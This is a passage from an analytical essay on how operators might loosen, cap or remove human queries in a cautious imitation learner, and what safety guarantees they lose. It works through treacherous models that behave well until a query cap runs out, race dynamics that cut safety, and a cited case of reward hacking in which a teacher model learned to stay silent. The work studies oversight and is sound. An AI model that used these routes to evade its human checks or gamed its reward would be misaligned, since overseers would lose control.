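Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm won't leave those tasks alone, because it gets all the savings from automation and pays for only part of the damage. In their model, a firm picks the verification budget that minimises the cost of checking plus its own share of the expected harm, so a weaker penalty leads to a smaller budget. Suppose that checking would cost $100,000 a year and prevent $1 million in expected damage, most of it to other people. A firm that would have to pay for 5% of the damage would be spending $100,000 to avoid paying $50,000, so it does better to skip the checks.

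Competition makes this worse if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, because they won't pay extra for checking and the firms that do it lose sales to cheaper ones. Each firm's checking also produces tools and lessons that competitors can use for free, which gives firms another reason to leave the checking to others.

Catalini and colleagues don't test this theoretical argument against data on real firms. The result depends heavily on how much of the damage a firm has to pay for. Their model predicts that firms will hire experts where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence.

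Answering a query can also be much quicker than verification in their sense, which means establishing whether a result was good and may take years. The demonstrator only has to say what she would do, which may take two minutes even if the consequences stay hidden for a decade. The imitator could therefore do some of the work in the Runaway Risk Zone at an ordinary hourly rate for her time. But if she would make a bad investment, the imitator is free to make it too.

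### A race between developers

Catalini and colleagues theorize that firms neglect safety because other people suffer the consequences. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that competitors can also neglect safety when a disaster would hurt them as much as anyone else.

In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

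Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all of them have chosen the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n on average. Nobody has a reason to change course when the gain equals the loss, which gives

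s = μ/(e·n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With full enmity and μ = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while with five teams it is 80%. If each of two teams knows its own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances. If μ is 2, two teams that know nothing about capabilities take every precaution and the risk disappears, because capability counts for so much that skipping precautions gains them little.

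This model applies to asking a human if the queries slow the AI's development. By the earlier figures, a developer with a 4% query rate would work almost six times faster if it stopped asking, which could decide the race. At one query in 1,200 decisions, stopping would make it only 10% faster. Rare queries therefore have the same effect as a high μ, leaving developers less to gain from unsafe shortcuts.

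The model fits ordinary business much less well. In the model, the first team to finish takes the only prize, but a travel agency that books restaurants a little more slowly doesn't lose all its clients at once. The teams also choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another's mistakes, whereas an agency can respond when it sees a careless rival lose clients.

Catalini and colleagues also model a race between countries, and conclude that rivalry pushes safety down to the lowest workable level. Each country maximises its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. Because they include no penalty for a disaster and assume that safety slows progress, a country would choose minimum safety even if it had no opponent. Their conclusion therefore comes from leaving out the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues include it, so their result is better evidence that rivalry itself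 can be dangerous.

### When the slower system survives

So far the cost model has treated every decision as equally good, which is unfair to a system that asks in order to avoid errors. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, study programs that send difficult cases to experts, and allow the cost of using an expert to combine a charge for wrong answers with a fixed fee. The same can be done here. Let D be what a serious error costs the firm, p_r and p_i the error rates of the rival and the imitator, and v the cost of one second's delay. If customers pay both firms the same price, the imitator is the better business when

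D · (p_r − p_i) > θ_q · (c_h + v · t_h)

The left side is the damage that asking prevents per decision, and the right side is the cost of asking. Dividing both sides by θ_q shows that a query is worthwhile if the damage it prevents on average exceeds the price of the answer plus the cost of waiting. If one query in 100 prevents an error, each query costs $2 and waiting costs nothing, asking is worthwhile when an error costs more than $200.

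At the travel agency, 487 queries at $2 each would cost $974, or about $325 per client. The queries pay for themselves if they keep a client who would otherwise leave and who is worth more than $325 to the agency. The agency can spend far more per decision than the rival and still make more money.

In GDPval, which tests AI models on professional work, expert graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 failed to win on 61% of tasks, so at most about 1.8% of its results were catastrophic. If an $86 review of each result caught every catastrophe, it would pay for itself once a catastrophe cost the firm roughly $4,700. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that. GDPval's cost comparison leaves out the cost of such mistakes, so it understates the value of review where errors are expensive.

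A rival that never asks may not be good enough for some work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it sets for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But as models improve and make fewer mistakes, p_r falls, and each query prevents less damage.

The cost of waiting, v, is often small. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and examined 86 systems in use or in pilot trials. Of the 53 whose builders answered a question about speed, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. The researchers also studied 20 cases in depth. Fifteen of those, including one that prepared insurance approvals for doctors, could work in the background, some overnight. The other five had to respond in real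 time. They included voice agents, where a two-minute silence would probably end the conversation.

In the survey, 68% of systems also took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and builders named reliability as their biggest challenge. The firms surveyed were willing to give up some of what their agents could do in return for control.

This is good evidence that a slower system can find customers, but it comes from a market where the alternative was usually a person. Builders told Pan and colleagues that agents that took minutes were still about ten times faster than people doing the same work. Customers might become less patient once a competitor offers the same service in seconds. The survey also drew largely on the researchers' own contacts and events, and it ended in October 2025. Of its respondents, 80% built agents to raise productivity and only 12% to reduce risk.

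Customers may also pay more for careful work, which would let the imitator survive despite its higher costs. Catalini and colleagues expect a premium for work with a trustworthy record of who made it and who approved it. At a 1% query rate and $2 per query, the imitator needs to charge only two cents more per decision to match the rival's profit. But buyers will pay the premium only if they believe the record and care about the risk. Clients care a great deal when a bad booking loses them a holiday, but they may prefer the lower price when the risk is a tiny chance that their agency harms strangers.

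The imitator's safety guarantee concerns rare, terrible events, for which the firm's interest can differ sharply from everyone else's. Suppose that one query in a billion prevents a disaster that would cost $10 billion. The average query is then worth $10 to society, five times its $2 cost. But a firm worth $100 million can lose at most $100 million, so the average query is worth only 10 cents to the firm, and for this reason alone it would rather not ask.

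## Why would rarer questions tempt an operator to loosen the threshold?

A firm that pays for only part of the damage its system causes has a reason to make the system ask fewer questions, however often it asks now. Rarer questions can strengthen that reason, because each answer costs more and seems less useful. The pressure is greatest on an operator with one system and one person on call. An operator with thousands of similar systems can avoid most of the cost, but the questions may still seem pointless.

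### The textbook rule

C. K. Chow, a pioneer of pattern recognition, worked out when a machine should decline to decide. By 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had solved the problem both for a fixed charge per declined case and for a cap on the share of cases declined. With a fixed charge, and a human who always answers correctly, the machine should ask when

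p · D > c

Here p is the chance that the machine's own choice is wrong, D is the cost of an error and c is the price of a query. The machine should ask when p is above c/D. This threshold rises if queries become more expensive or if the operator pays only part of the cost of an error. For an error that costs $200 in total, the threshold works out as follows.

| Price of a query | Operator pays the full $200 | Operator pays 5% of it |
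|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1% | 20% |
| $5 | 2.5% | 50% |
| $20 | 10% | never asks |

Many operators can't put a price on a query, so they may instead cap the error rate on the cases the machine handles alone, or the share of cases it hands over. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which hands over the cases whose expected loss is above some cut-off. A cap on queries therefore implies a price. If the cap makes the machine ask only when its chance of a $200 error exceeds 10%, the operator is acting as if a query cost $20.

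Language models don't follow Chow's rule by default. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, with a hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and let them act or hand the decision to a human. One model handed over half its cases when the likely accuracy was about 53%, while others handed over most cases even at 90%. Most models also overestimated their own accuracy, which makes a system ask too rarely even when its operator has set the right threshold.

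The researchers then trained one model to calculate the expected cost of acting, and it made the right choice in almost every test. Its instructions stated how many times more costly an error was than a query. An operator can easily loosen such a system, since changing "20 times" to "4 times" raises the acceptable chance of error from 5% to 25%.

### Paying someone to be on call

Keeping a human demonstrator available for all 8,760 hours of the year costs $525,600 at $60 an hour, however few queries there are, so the cost per query rises as queries become rarer.

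| Queries | Standby cost per query |
|---|---|
| 100 a day | $14.40 |
| Ten a day | $144 |
| One a day | $1,440 |
| One a week | about $10,100 |

At one two-minute query a day, the demonstrator spends about 12 hours a year answering questions and the rest of the paid time waiting. If one query in 100 prevents an error, keeping the demonstrator available pays for itself when an error costs more than $14,400 at ten queries a day, or more than $144,000 at one query a day.

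Asking half as often would leave the standby bill unchanged, so the $1,440 should not go into Chow's rule as the price of a query. Once a demonstrator is on call, one more question adds only a short delay and takes two minutes that the operator has already paid for. An operator with an idle demonstrator should therefore let the imitator ask more often, if the delay does little harm.

The standby cost gives the operator little reason to raise α slightly, but a strong reason to have no one on call, or at least to cut the hours. Cover for a 40-hour week costs about $125,000 a year, about $400,000 less than round-the-clock cover, but outside those hours the imitator has to wait or act alone. A manager who divides the annual bill by the number of answers may still conclude that the system asks too many expensive questions, and loosen the threshold for the wrong reason.

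### Answers that change nothing

A very cautious imitator could probably answer most of its questions itself. Suppose that its leading model assigns a 100% chance to the demonstrator approving a refund, while a model with one-millionth of the total weight assigns a 100% chance to her refusing. If α is less than one in a million, both models are in the top set and the imitator asks, even though its own weights imply a 99.9999% chance that she will approve.

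Under Chow's rule, a $2 question would be worth asking here only if an error cost more than $2 million. When two models are each certain of a different action, α plays the same role as c/D, the cost of a question divided by the cost of an error. The travel agency's α of 10⁻¹⁴ would make sense at $2 per question if an error cost $200 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year.

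An agency that would lose $2,000 if a client left might therefore want an α of 0.001. But Theorem 2's upper limit on the chance of ever losing the correct model, α/w(π^d), would then be 531, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. So an operator who sensibly weighs the cost of each query against the cost of an ordinary error could end up with no guarantee.

Chow's rule also assumes that the machine's probabilities are right. The imitator's caution guards against cases where they are wrong, such as when a false model has gained nearly all the weight by predicting well so far. But the operator sees only that hundreds of answers in a row have matched the leading model.

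### What a clean record is worth

An operator who has never had an accident may conclude that the questions were unnecessary. Surgeons face a similar temptation when an operation has gone well every time. For n operations without a complication, where n is above 30, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend using about 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the complication rate.

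If each decision independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A system that has made 10,000 decisions without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate as high as three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a disaster happens less than once in a billion decisions, the operator would need three billion decisions without one. At one decision a second, that takes 95 years.

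Even that record would show how the system does with its demonstrator, and the operator wants to know how it would do without her. The answers to past queries are better evidence. If 1,000 answers all matched what the imitator would have done, the upper limit on the rate at which her answers differ from its guesses is 0.3%. If acting on a wrong guess costs $3,000, a query could be worth as much as $9.

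Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn against using such upper limits in further calculations in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), and recommend starting from everything already known about the risk. They also caution that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting decisions, as they do here. With a prior that treats every error rate as equally likely, the expected rate after 1,000 matching answers is about 0.1%, so the average query is worth $3. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, the expected rate is about 0.05%, so the average query is worth $1.50. If each query costs $2, it is worth continuing to ask under the first prior but not the second.

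Rarer queries also make this evidence slower to collect. At one query a day, 1,000 answers take almost three years. The rule of 3/n holds only if the chance of failure stays the same, so it offers no protection against treacherous models.

### A demonstrator out of practice

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an industrial operator may have to take over a process by hand when automation fails, although physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves the process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may therefore have become inexperienced again. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this point to people who check the output of language models. Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect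 Automation* (2013) quotes the psychologist James Reason on how automation that rarely fails gives its operators little practice.

Demonstrators also pay less attention when questions are rare. Someone who gets a question once a week will be busy with something else when it arrives, and will have to find out what has happened since the last one.

The simple form of Chow's rule leaves this out because it assumes the human is never wrong. If the human errs with probability h, asking is worthwhile when (p − h) · D > c. Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time in the cases it would ask about, and an error costs $200. If the demonstrator is wrong 1% of the time, each query is worth $8. If her error rate rises to 4.5%, a query is worth only $1, and the operator has a sound reason to stop paying $2 for it.

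An imitator's guarantee compares it with the demonstrator as she currently is, so the correct model has to predict how her choices change as she loses practice. The travel agency's list contains only models of someone with steady habits. If her habits change, none of these models is correct, and a copy of her from the first year might do better than she does in the fifth.

Bainbridge's evidence concerns the manual control of industrial processes, and the judgement needed to choose a restaurant may fade more slowly. Practice should also cost little where the operator already pays a demonstrator to wait for questions. The demonstrator could practise on old cases during idle hours, which would delay no one, or the operator could lower α so that the imitator asks more often.

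### When a budget sets the threshold

Some designs tie the threshold to the human's availability. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot controller whose operator chooses the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help, for example 1%.

The robot scores each situation for novelty and risk. To measure novelty, it compares the actions proposed by several programs that learned from different samples of the demonstrations. A wide spread means the situation is unfamiliar. To measure risk, another program estimates the chance that the robot will fail at its task. With a 1% budget, the robot calls for help when either score is higher than in 99% of the situations it has met so far. It takes back control when its own action would be close to the person's and the estimated risk is below the median.

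This calculation does not include the harm an error could do. If the robot moved to a workplace where a tenth of situations were dangerous, its cut-offs would rise as the new scores came in, until it again asked only in about the riskiest 1% of situations. The ThriftyDAgger paper suggests that the budget could be much lower at night, when fewer people are available, and lower in deployment than in training. Both changes would loosen the threshold.

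They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg.

| Who decides when the person takes over | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| The person (HG-DAgger) | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho's method | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger learned more from its interventions than the other methods did, but without a person it still failed on about a quarter of attempts. The budget also limited the number of handovers but not their length. When the trained robot succeeded with help, it called for a person 1.35 times per attempt on average, and the person chose about a fifth of all the actions.

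A second test showed that well-chosen questions save a lot of human time. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 under the next-best methods, and the players found more pairs than with the other methods that call for help.

Later researchers have tried to choose the questions better. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) proved that a system that can ask in only 1% of cases should choose those where human input is expected to reduce the loss most. Asking about a risky case wastes a question if the human would do no better. The web agents in *When and What to Teach* (2026) similarly ask only when past outcomes suggest that the teacher can solve the problem. DeSalvo and colleagues study a budget that covers only the training period. It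 cuts queries to below 40% of the usual number but doesn't reduce the cost of keeping someone on call afterwards.

ThriftyDAgger also wastes some of its questions. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) found in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that it often asked for help on straight roads in a driving simulator. Their own program learns to predict when the expert would step in, and is meant to ask less as its driving improves. With about the same amount of expert help, it reached a success rate of 82%, against 58% for ThriftyDAgger. Trained programs stood in for the human experts.

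In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) had real people correct a robot arm. Their method estimates how far a task has progressed and calls for help when progress drops sharply or stalls. ThriftyDAgger often asked for help during attempts that were going well, while Reward-DAgger rarely did. After two rounds of corrections on a block-stacking task, the robot's success rate had risen from 65% to 80% with Reward-DAgger and fallen to 55% with ThriftyDAgger. But Reward-DAgger asks only after something has started to go wrong, which Li and colleagues admit makes it less suitable for high-risk work. An imitator meant to prevent a first disaster has to ask before there is any sign of one.

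A fixed cap on questions is even simpler. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. A limit of one to three optional questions per task reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. Once an agent had used up its questions, it continued without asking.

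An operator handling product returns could reasonably accept that exchange. But these figures are averages over ordinary tasks, and one disaster in a million sessions would hardly affect them. The cap also applies to the third or fourth question, whatever it is about.

### One team for many systems

A good reply to the argument from standby cost is that when queries are very rare, an operator can save little money by asking even less. At one two-minute query a day, the demonstrator's time spent answering costs $730 a year, so halving the query rate would save only $365. Keeping a demonstrator on standby costs 720 times as much as the answers, but many systems can share that cost.

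*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 robots with 10 supervisors. Each robot received a priority score, and a free supervisor went to the robot with the highest. The best version put stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. It achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the comparison methods, although trained programs again stood in for people. At $60 an hour, one supervisor for every ten robots cuts the standby cost to about $53,000 per robot a year.

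When queries are rare, many more systems can share the same people. If 1,000 systems each ask one two-minute question a day, answering them takes 33 hours a day, which keeps an average of 1.4 people busy. With four people on duty at all hours, a standard queueing formula gives about a 6% chance that a query has to wait.

| Systems, each asking once a day | People on duty | Cost per query | Cost per system per year |
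|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,440 | $525,600 |
| 100 | 1 | $14.40 | $5,256 |
| 1,000 | 4 | $5.76 | $2,102 |

If each system asks only once in 100 days, 10,000 systems can share one person on duty for about $53 a year per system. That standby cost is hardly a reason to remove the human. An operator with a single system could get much the same result by buying answers from a service with many customers.

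Sharing works only if the same people can answer every system's questions. The travel agency's demonstrator knows three particular clients, and a stranger who serves 1,000 agencies wouldn't make the same choices. Hoque, Chen and colleagues assume that all supervisors act alike, understand each robot's situation perfectly and can switch between robots without delay. If a supervisor needs ten minutes to catch up before each two-minute answer, the 1,000 systems keep 8.3 people busy instead of 1.4.

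In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, ranking robots by uncertainty worked less well with real people than with the programs that had simulated them. A person can choose any of several equally good ways to push a block, so a robot may be very uncertain about the next action even when it doesn't need help. Cohen and colleagues' imitator can represent this variety as probabilities, but if several people answer its queries, the correct model has to predict the whole team's choices.

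### When every system asks at once

The queueing calculation also assumes that queries arrive independently. *Fleet-DAgger* treats its robots as independent, although they run the same program and so are likely to find the same situations unfamiliar. An airline strike, for example, could lead 1,000 travel systems to ask for help within a few minutes.

Four people who take two minutes per answer would need more than eight hours to clear that queue. To answer everyone within ten minutes, the operator would need 200 people on duty. Keeping that many available at all times would cost $105 million a year, so sharing would no longer make standby cheap.

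The surge is easier to handle if all the systems are asking the same question and can share the answers. By the earlier estimate, the imitator needs about 140 answers to learn one client's tastes. If it needed as many to learn how the demonstrator responds to a strike, four people could provide them in 70 minutes. But if the right response depends on each traveller's plans, the imitator learns little about one traveller from an answer about another.

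The operator can let the queue build up when waiting is safe, but is tempted to let the systems proceed when it isn't. In *Fleet-DAgger*, a robot that gets no supervisor keeps following its own program unless it is stuck. An imitator that did this would act while its models disagreed, which has the same effect as loosening the threshold. This would happen across the whole fleet, in a situation that none of the systems had learned to handle.

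## What is lost when the threshold is loosened or the human is replaced?

An operator can make an imitator ask less by raising α, capping its queries, letting it act when nobody answers, or removing the demonstrator. The operator could also have an AI answer the queries instead of the demonstrator. These changes all save money, but they damage the guarantee in different ways. Raising α makes an unlikely failure more likely, while removing the demonstrator takes out a step of the proof.

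### Raising α

Theorem 2 limits the chance of ever losing the correct model to α/w(π^d). At the travel agency, all 531,441 models start with equal weight, which gives the limits below. The last column uses the earlier estimate that about three answers double the odds in favour of the correct model.

| α | Limit on the chance of losing the correct model | Rough number of answers needed |
|---|---|---|
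| 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 in a billion | 420 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.5% | 240 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5% | 210 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53% | 180 |

Loosening the threshold from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁸ would save about 180 answers, or $360 at $2 each, but it would raise the limit a millionfold. For an agency that cares about the guarantee, the saving is too small to justify the change.

The 53% is only an upper limit, but the correct model can drop out at that setting. Suppose a client wants each of the four restaurant features one night in three. The demonstrator then says yes to all four one time in 81. If that is the first answer of the run, the correct model's share of the weight falls to about one in 8.5 million, which is too small to stay in the top set at α = 10⁻⁶ but large enough at 10⁻⁷. The correct model would probably return after more answers, since the imitator would still be asking often. But Theorem 5, the main safety result, covers only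 runs in which the correct model never leaves.

If the operator raises α partway through a run, the risk of losing the correct model depends on how much weight that model has by then. Late in a run at the travel agency, it has nearly all the weight, so raising α to 10⁻⁶ would create only about a one-in-a-million chance of losing the model from then on.

A treacherous model changes this completely. Suppose one starts with a million times the weight of the correct model and makes exactly the same predictions for years. The ratio doesn't change, because the answers haven't favoured either model. With α at 10⁻⁹, both models are in the top set, and the treacherous model's first error causes a query. If the operator raises α to 10⁻⁵, the correct model drops out immediately and nothing stops the error. The operator can't tell which of these situations applies.

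### No usable number for the risk

To decide whether saving $360 is worth it, the operator would like to know the total risk. For any bad event B,

P(B under the imitator) ≤ Theorem 5's ceiling + α/w(π^d)

Raising α lowers the first term and raises the second. The first term falls because Theorem 5 assumes that the correct model is in the top set, and under that assumption queries only add to the probability of a bad action. At α = 1, the top set contains only the leading model, so the imitator never asks. If that model were always correct, the imitator would copy the demonstrator perfectly. An operator who looked only at Theorem 5 would therefore conclude that the least cautious setting was the safest.

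The first term is also far too high to be useful. Let s be Theorem 1's ceiling, which is 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ at the travel agency when α is 10⁻¹⁴. In the tightest form that appears in the proof by Cohen and colleagues, Theorem 5's ceiling for a run of t steps is below 100% only if

P(B if the demonstrator acts throughout) < e^(−(t²s)^(1/3))

For the simulated run of 32,768 steps, this is about e^(−6×10¹⁹). Nothing that can happen at the agency is that unlikely. On any step, the least likely combination of client and answer has a probability of 1/16 × 1/81, or 1/1,296, so even the least likely run has a probability of at least (1/1,296)^32,768, or about e^(−235,000). Raising α doesn't help, because even at α = 1 the event would have to be rarer than e^(−615,000).

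The result is still useful for things the demonstrator would never do, such as leaving out a Michelin star for a client who always insists on one. Theorem 5's ceiling for these is zero, so the total risk is at most α/w(π^d), or five in a billion at the original setting. But a realistic model of a person would rarely assign anything exactly zero probability. For events that are very rare, the operator knows how much a higher α would save but has no proven figure for the risk.

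No client quit in 20 simulation runs, but at 95% confidence this result is consistent with a client quitting in up to 14% of runs.

### Capping the queries

Suppose the operator allows a fixed number of queries and the imitator has used them all. Its models still disagree sometimes, and when they do, the lowest values add up to less than 1, but the imitator can no longer assign the leftover probability to asking the demonstrator.

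The proof of Theorem 5 fails once the queries run out. It limits the probability of each action to (1 + θ_q) times the demonstrator's, and the θ_q part of that limit depends on her choosing the action when asked. Without queries, the leftover θ_q must be assigned some other way, and the proof no longer limits what follows.

Theorem 2 still holds. Once the queries run out, the weights stop changing, so if the correct model is in the top set at that point, it stays there. An operator could therefore truthfully say that the imitator still counts the correct model among its top candidates, although this no longer keeps its actions safe.

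In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano considered a cap of a billion queries. If there are two billion treacherous models, and each picks a different one of the two billion best moments to do damage, the queries can cover at most half of those moments. At some of them, the chance of a query is therefore at most one half, so the expected loss is at least half the damage possible at the two-billionth best moment.

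Cohen replied that this strategy requires some treacherous models to be willing to sacrifice themselves. The imitator asks the demonstrator only when a model departs from the others, so a billion treacherous models would have to err and be caught before the rest could benefit. Another commenter suggested that some models might do this because they prefer any treacherous model's success to none. Cohen expected such models to have little total weight.

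A fixed cap on the number of queries makes the attack easier than either side of this exchange assumes. Each model's predictions can depend on the whole history, including the number of queries so far. A false model can therefore predict perfectly until the last permitted query and make errors afterwards, without help from any other model. A program needs only about 30 extra bits to store a number as large as a billion, and fewer for a round number, so such models could have substantial prior weight. Cohen thinks about the burden of querying as a long-run share of steps, and a cap on that share doesn't set a last query after which a false model could start making errors.

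Plaut and colleagues' impossibility theorem also covers fixed caps, since a fixed number of queries becomes a vanishing share of the steps as a run gets longer. Their proof relies on the same unanswered questions recurring. If every step of a long run raised its own small question, even a learner that got all of them wrong would survive about 61% of the time when L = 1. A cap is therefore most dangerous when it leaves a gap in the learner's knowledge that affects thousands of later decisions.

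### Acting by default

The operator can send the leftover probability to one default action. Every other action then has at most the demonstrator's probability on that step, which is safer than before. The default action's probability is its lowest value plus all of θ_q, which can be any multiple of the demonstrator's probability for that action.

In the refund example, the lowest values were 0.6 for approving and 0.1 for refusing, which left a query probability of 0.3. If the imitator refuses by default instead of asking, it refuses with probability 0.4. A clerk who behaved like Model A would refuse only 10% of the time, so customers would get four times as many refusals from the imitator. That may be annoying but acceptable for refunds, and unacceptable for requests for urgent medicine.

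Liaw and Plaut analyse the favourable case, where doing nothing always earns zero. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. In this setting, doing nothing is a good fallback when nobody answers a query.

Outside that setting, doing nothing can be dangerous too. Christiano asked whether many systems might all stop at once. One refund program that stops for the night causes a delay, but if every payment system in a country stops, people can't buy food. Kosoy's proposed algorithm assumes that asking never makes safe behaviour unsafe, an assumption Kosoy said should be questioned.

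Scoring can also give a system a reason to avoid its default. In their 2024 paper on restraining reward-seeking systems, Cohen and colleagues let the system refuse to pick an action. They note that scoring unfinished runs as zero would encourage it to act whenever its constraint allows. That is safe if the constraint works, but if an operator has loosened the constraint, the same scoring encourages the system to use the extra freedom.

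### Removing the demonstrator

If no default is safe and nobody can answer, the simplest option is to rescale the lowest values so that they add up to 1. If the correct model is in the top set, each lowest value is at most the demonstrator's probability. Rescaling divides it by 1 − θ_q, so an action's probability can be up to 1/(1 − θ_q) times the demonstrator's. This bound follows from the definitions, not from a theorem in the paper.

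| Query probability θ_q | Limit with the demonstrator, 1 + θ_q | Limit without her, 1/(1 − θ_q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | none |

When θ_q is small, removing the demonstrator hardly changes the limit on a single step. If θ_q stays at 0.001 for 10,000 steps, the per-step factors multiply to about 22,000 with or without her. A disaster that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator could then have a chance of about one in 45,000. This worst case requires every step to push slightly towards disaster. If one bad action is enough, and she is equally unlikely to take it in every situation, the chance rises by only about 0.1%.

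θ_q tends towards zero as the demonstrator answers queries. Without her, the weights never change again, so a situation that confused the imitator once will confuse it the same way every time. If θ_q stays at 0.001, the limit doubles about every 700 steps and reaches roughly 10⁴³ after 100,000 steps.

The worst losses come in unfamiliar situations, where θ_q is close to 1. Suppose the refund clerk can also close a customer's account. The clerk would respond to a new kind of complaint by approving the refund 90% of the time, refusing it 9.9% and closing the account 0.1%. The correct model predicts these probabilities, but a false model in the top set assigns probability 1 to closing the account.

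| | Approve | Refuse | Close account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| False model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Total with the clerk available | 0.899 | 0.099 | 0.002 |
| After removing the clerk and rescaling | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The chance of closing the account roughly doubles to 0.2% when the clerk is available. Without the clerk, the imitator is certain to close it, even though the correct model is still in the top set.

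If the clerk would never close an account, all three lowest values are zero, an extreme case that Cohen and colleagues mention in the 2024 paper. There is then nothing to rescale, so the operator needs another rule. Following the model with the most weight would close the account whenever that model is the false one.

Operators with the same average query rate can face different kinds of risk. A rate of 0.1% could mean that θ_q is 0.001 on every step, or that it is 1 on one step in a thousand and 0 on the rest. In the second case, a run of 10,000 steps contains about ten decisions that the demonstrator would make herself. If she leaves, the proof doesn't limit what happens at any of them. The operator can check which case applies before removing her, because the imitator calculates θ_q on every step.

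Another replacement rule is to average all the models' predictions by weight, as an ordinary Bayesian imitator does. This always produces an action, but in new situations it must give some probability to things the demonstrator would never do. The 2024 paper proves this by noting that for each model of the demonstrator, the list also contains a longer program that makes identical predictions until some new event happens and then follows a different plan. If the change takes 20 extra bits to describe, the longer programs together have about a millionth of the weight. More training data doesn't reduce that share, because the two versions have made the same predictions so far.

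The system also can't safely learn the answers by itself. Plaut and colleagues describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or some other information, a learner can only guess, and it can't undo a wrong guess.

### Replacing the demonstrator with a stand-in

If an AI stand-in answers the queries, Cohen and colleagues' theorems can still hold, but with the stand-in as the demonstrator. The imitator is then unlikely to cause an event that the stand-in would almost never cause. If the stand-in is careless, the imitator may be just as careless without violating any theorem.

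The guarantee about the original person survives only if the stand-in is close to that person in a demanding sense. Suppose the correct model of the human is in the top set, and the stand-in never gives an action more than c times the human's probability. Then the limit on each step becomes

1 + c · θ_q

With c = 1 this is the original limit. If the stand-in is 500 times as likely as the clerk to close an account in a new situation, and θ_q is close to 1, the limit is about 500. The stand-in's accuracy in ordinary cases barely affects the limit, because the imitator asks mainly in unusual ones.

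Statistical closeness isn't enough either. Cohen and colleagues prove that a system can be arbitrarily close to a copy, and the copy arbitrarily close to a person, while the system is infinitely far from the person. They measure distance by KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence an action gives, on average, about which of two policies produced it. Suppose the clerk never closes an account, and a stand-in closes one every 2,000 queries on average. The operator would need about 6,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance of noticing the difference. But over 10,000 queries the stand-in would almost certainly close at least one account.

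They also tested using a copy of human behaviour, instead of a trusted person, as a restraint. A language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Training limited how far the teacher could move from the original model, Mixtral, which had learned to predict human text. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply earned a moderate reward. With the looser of two limits, an AI judge preferred the trained teacher's conversations to the original model's only 11% of the time.

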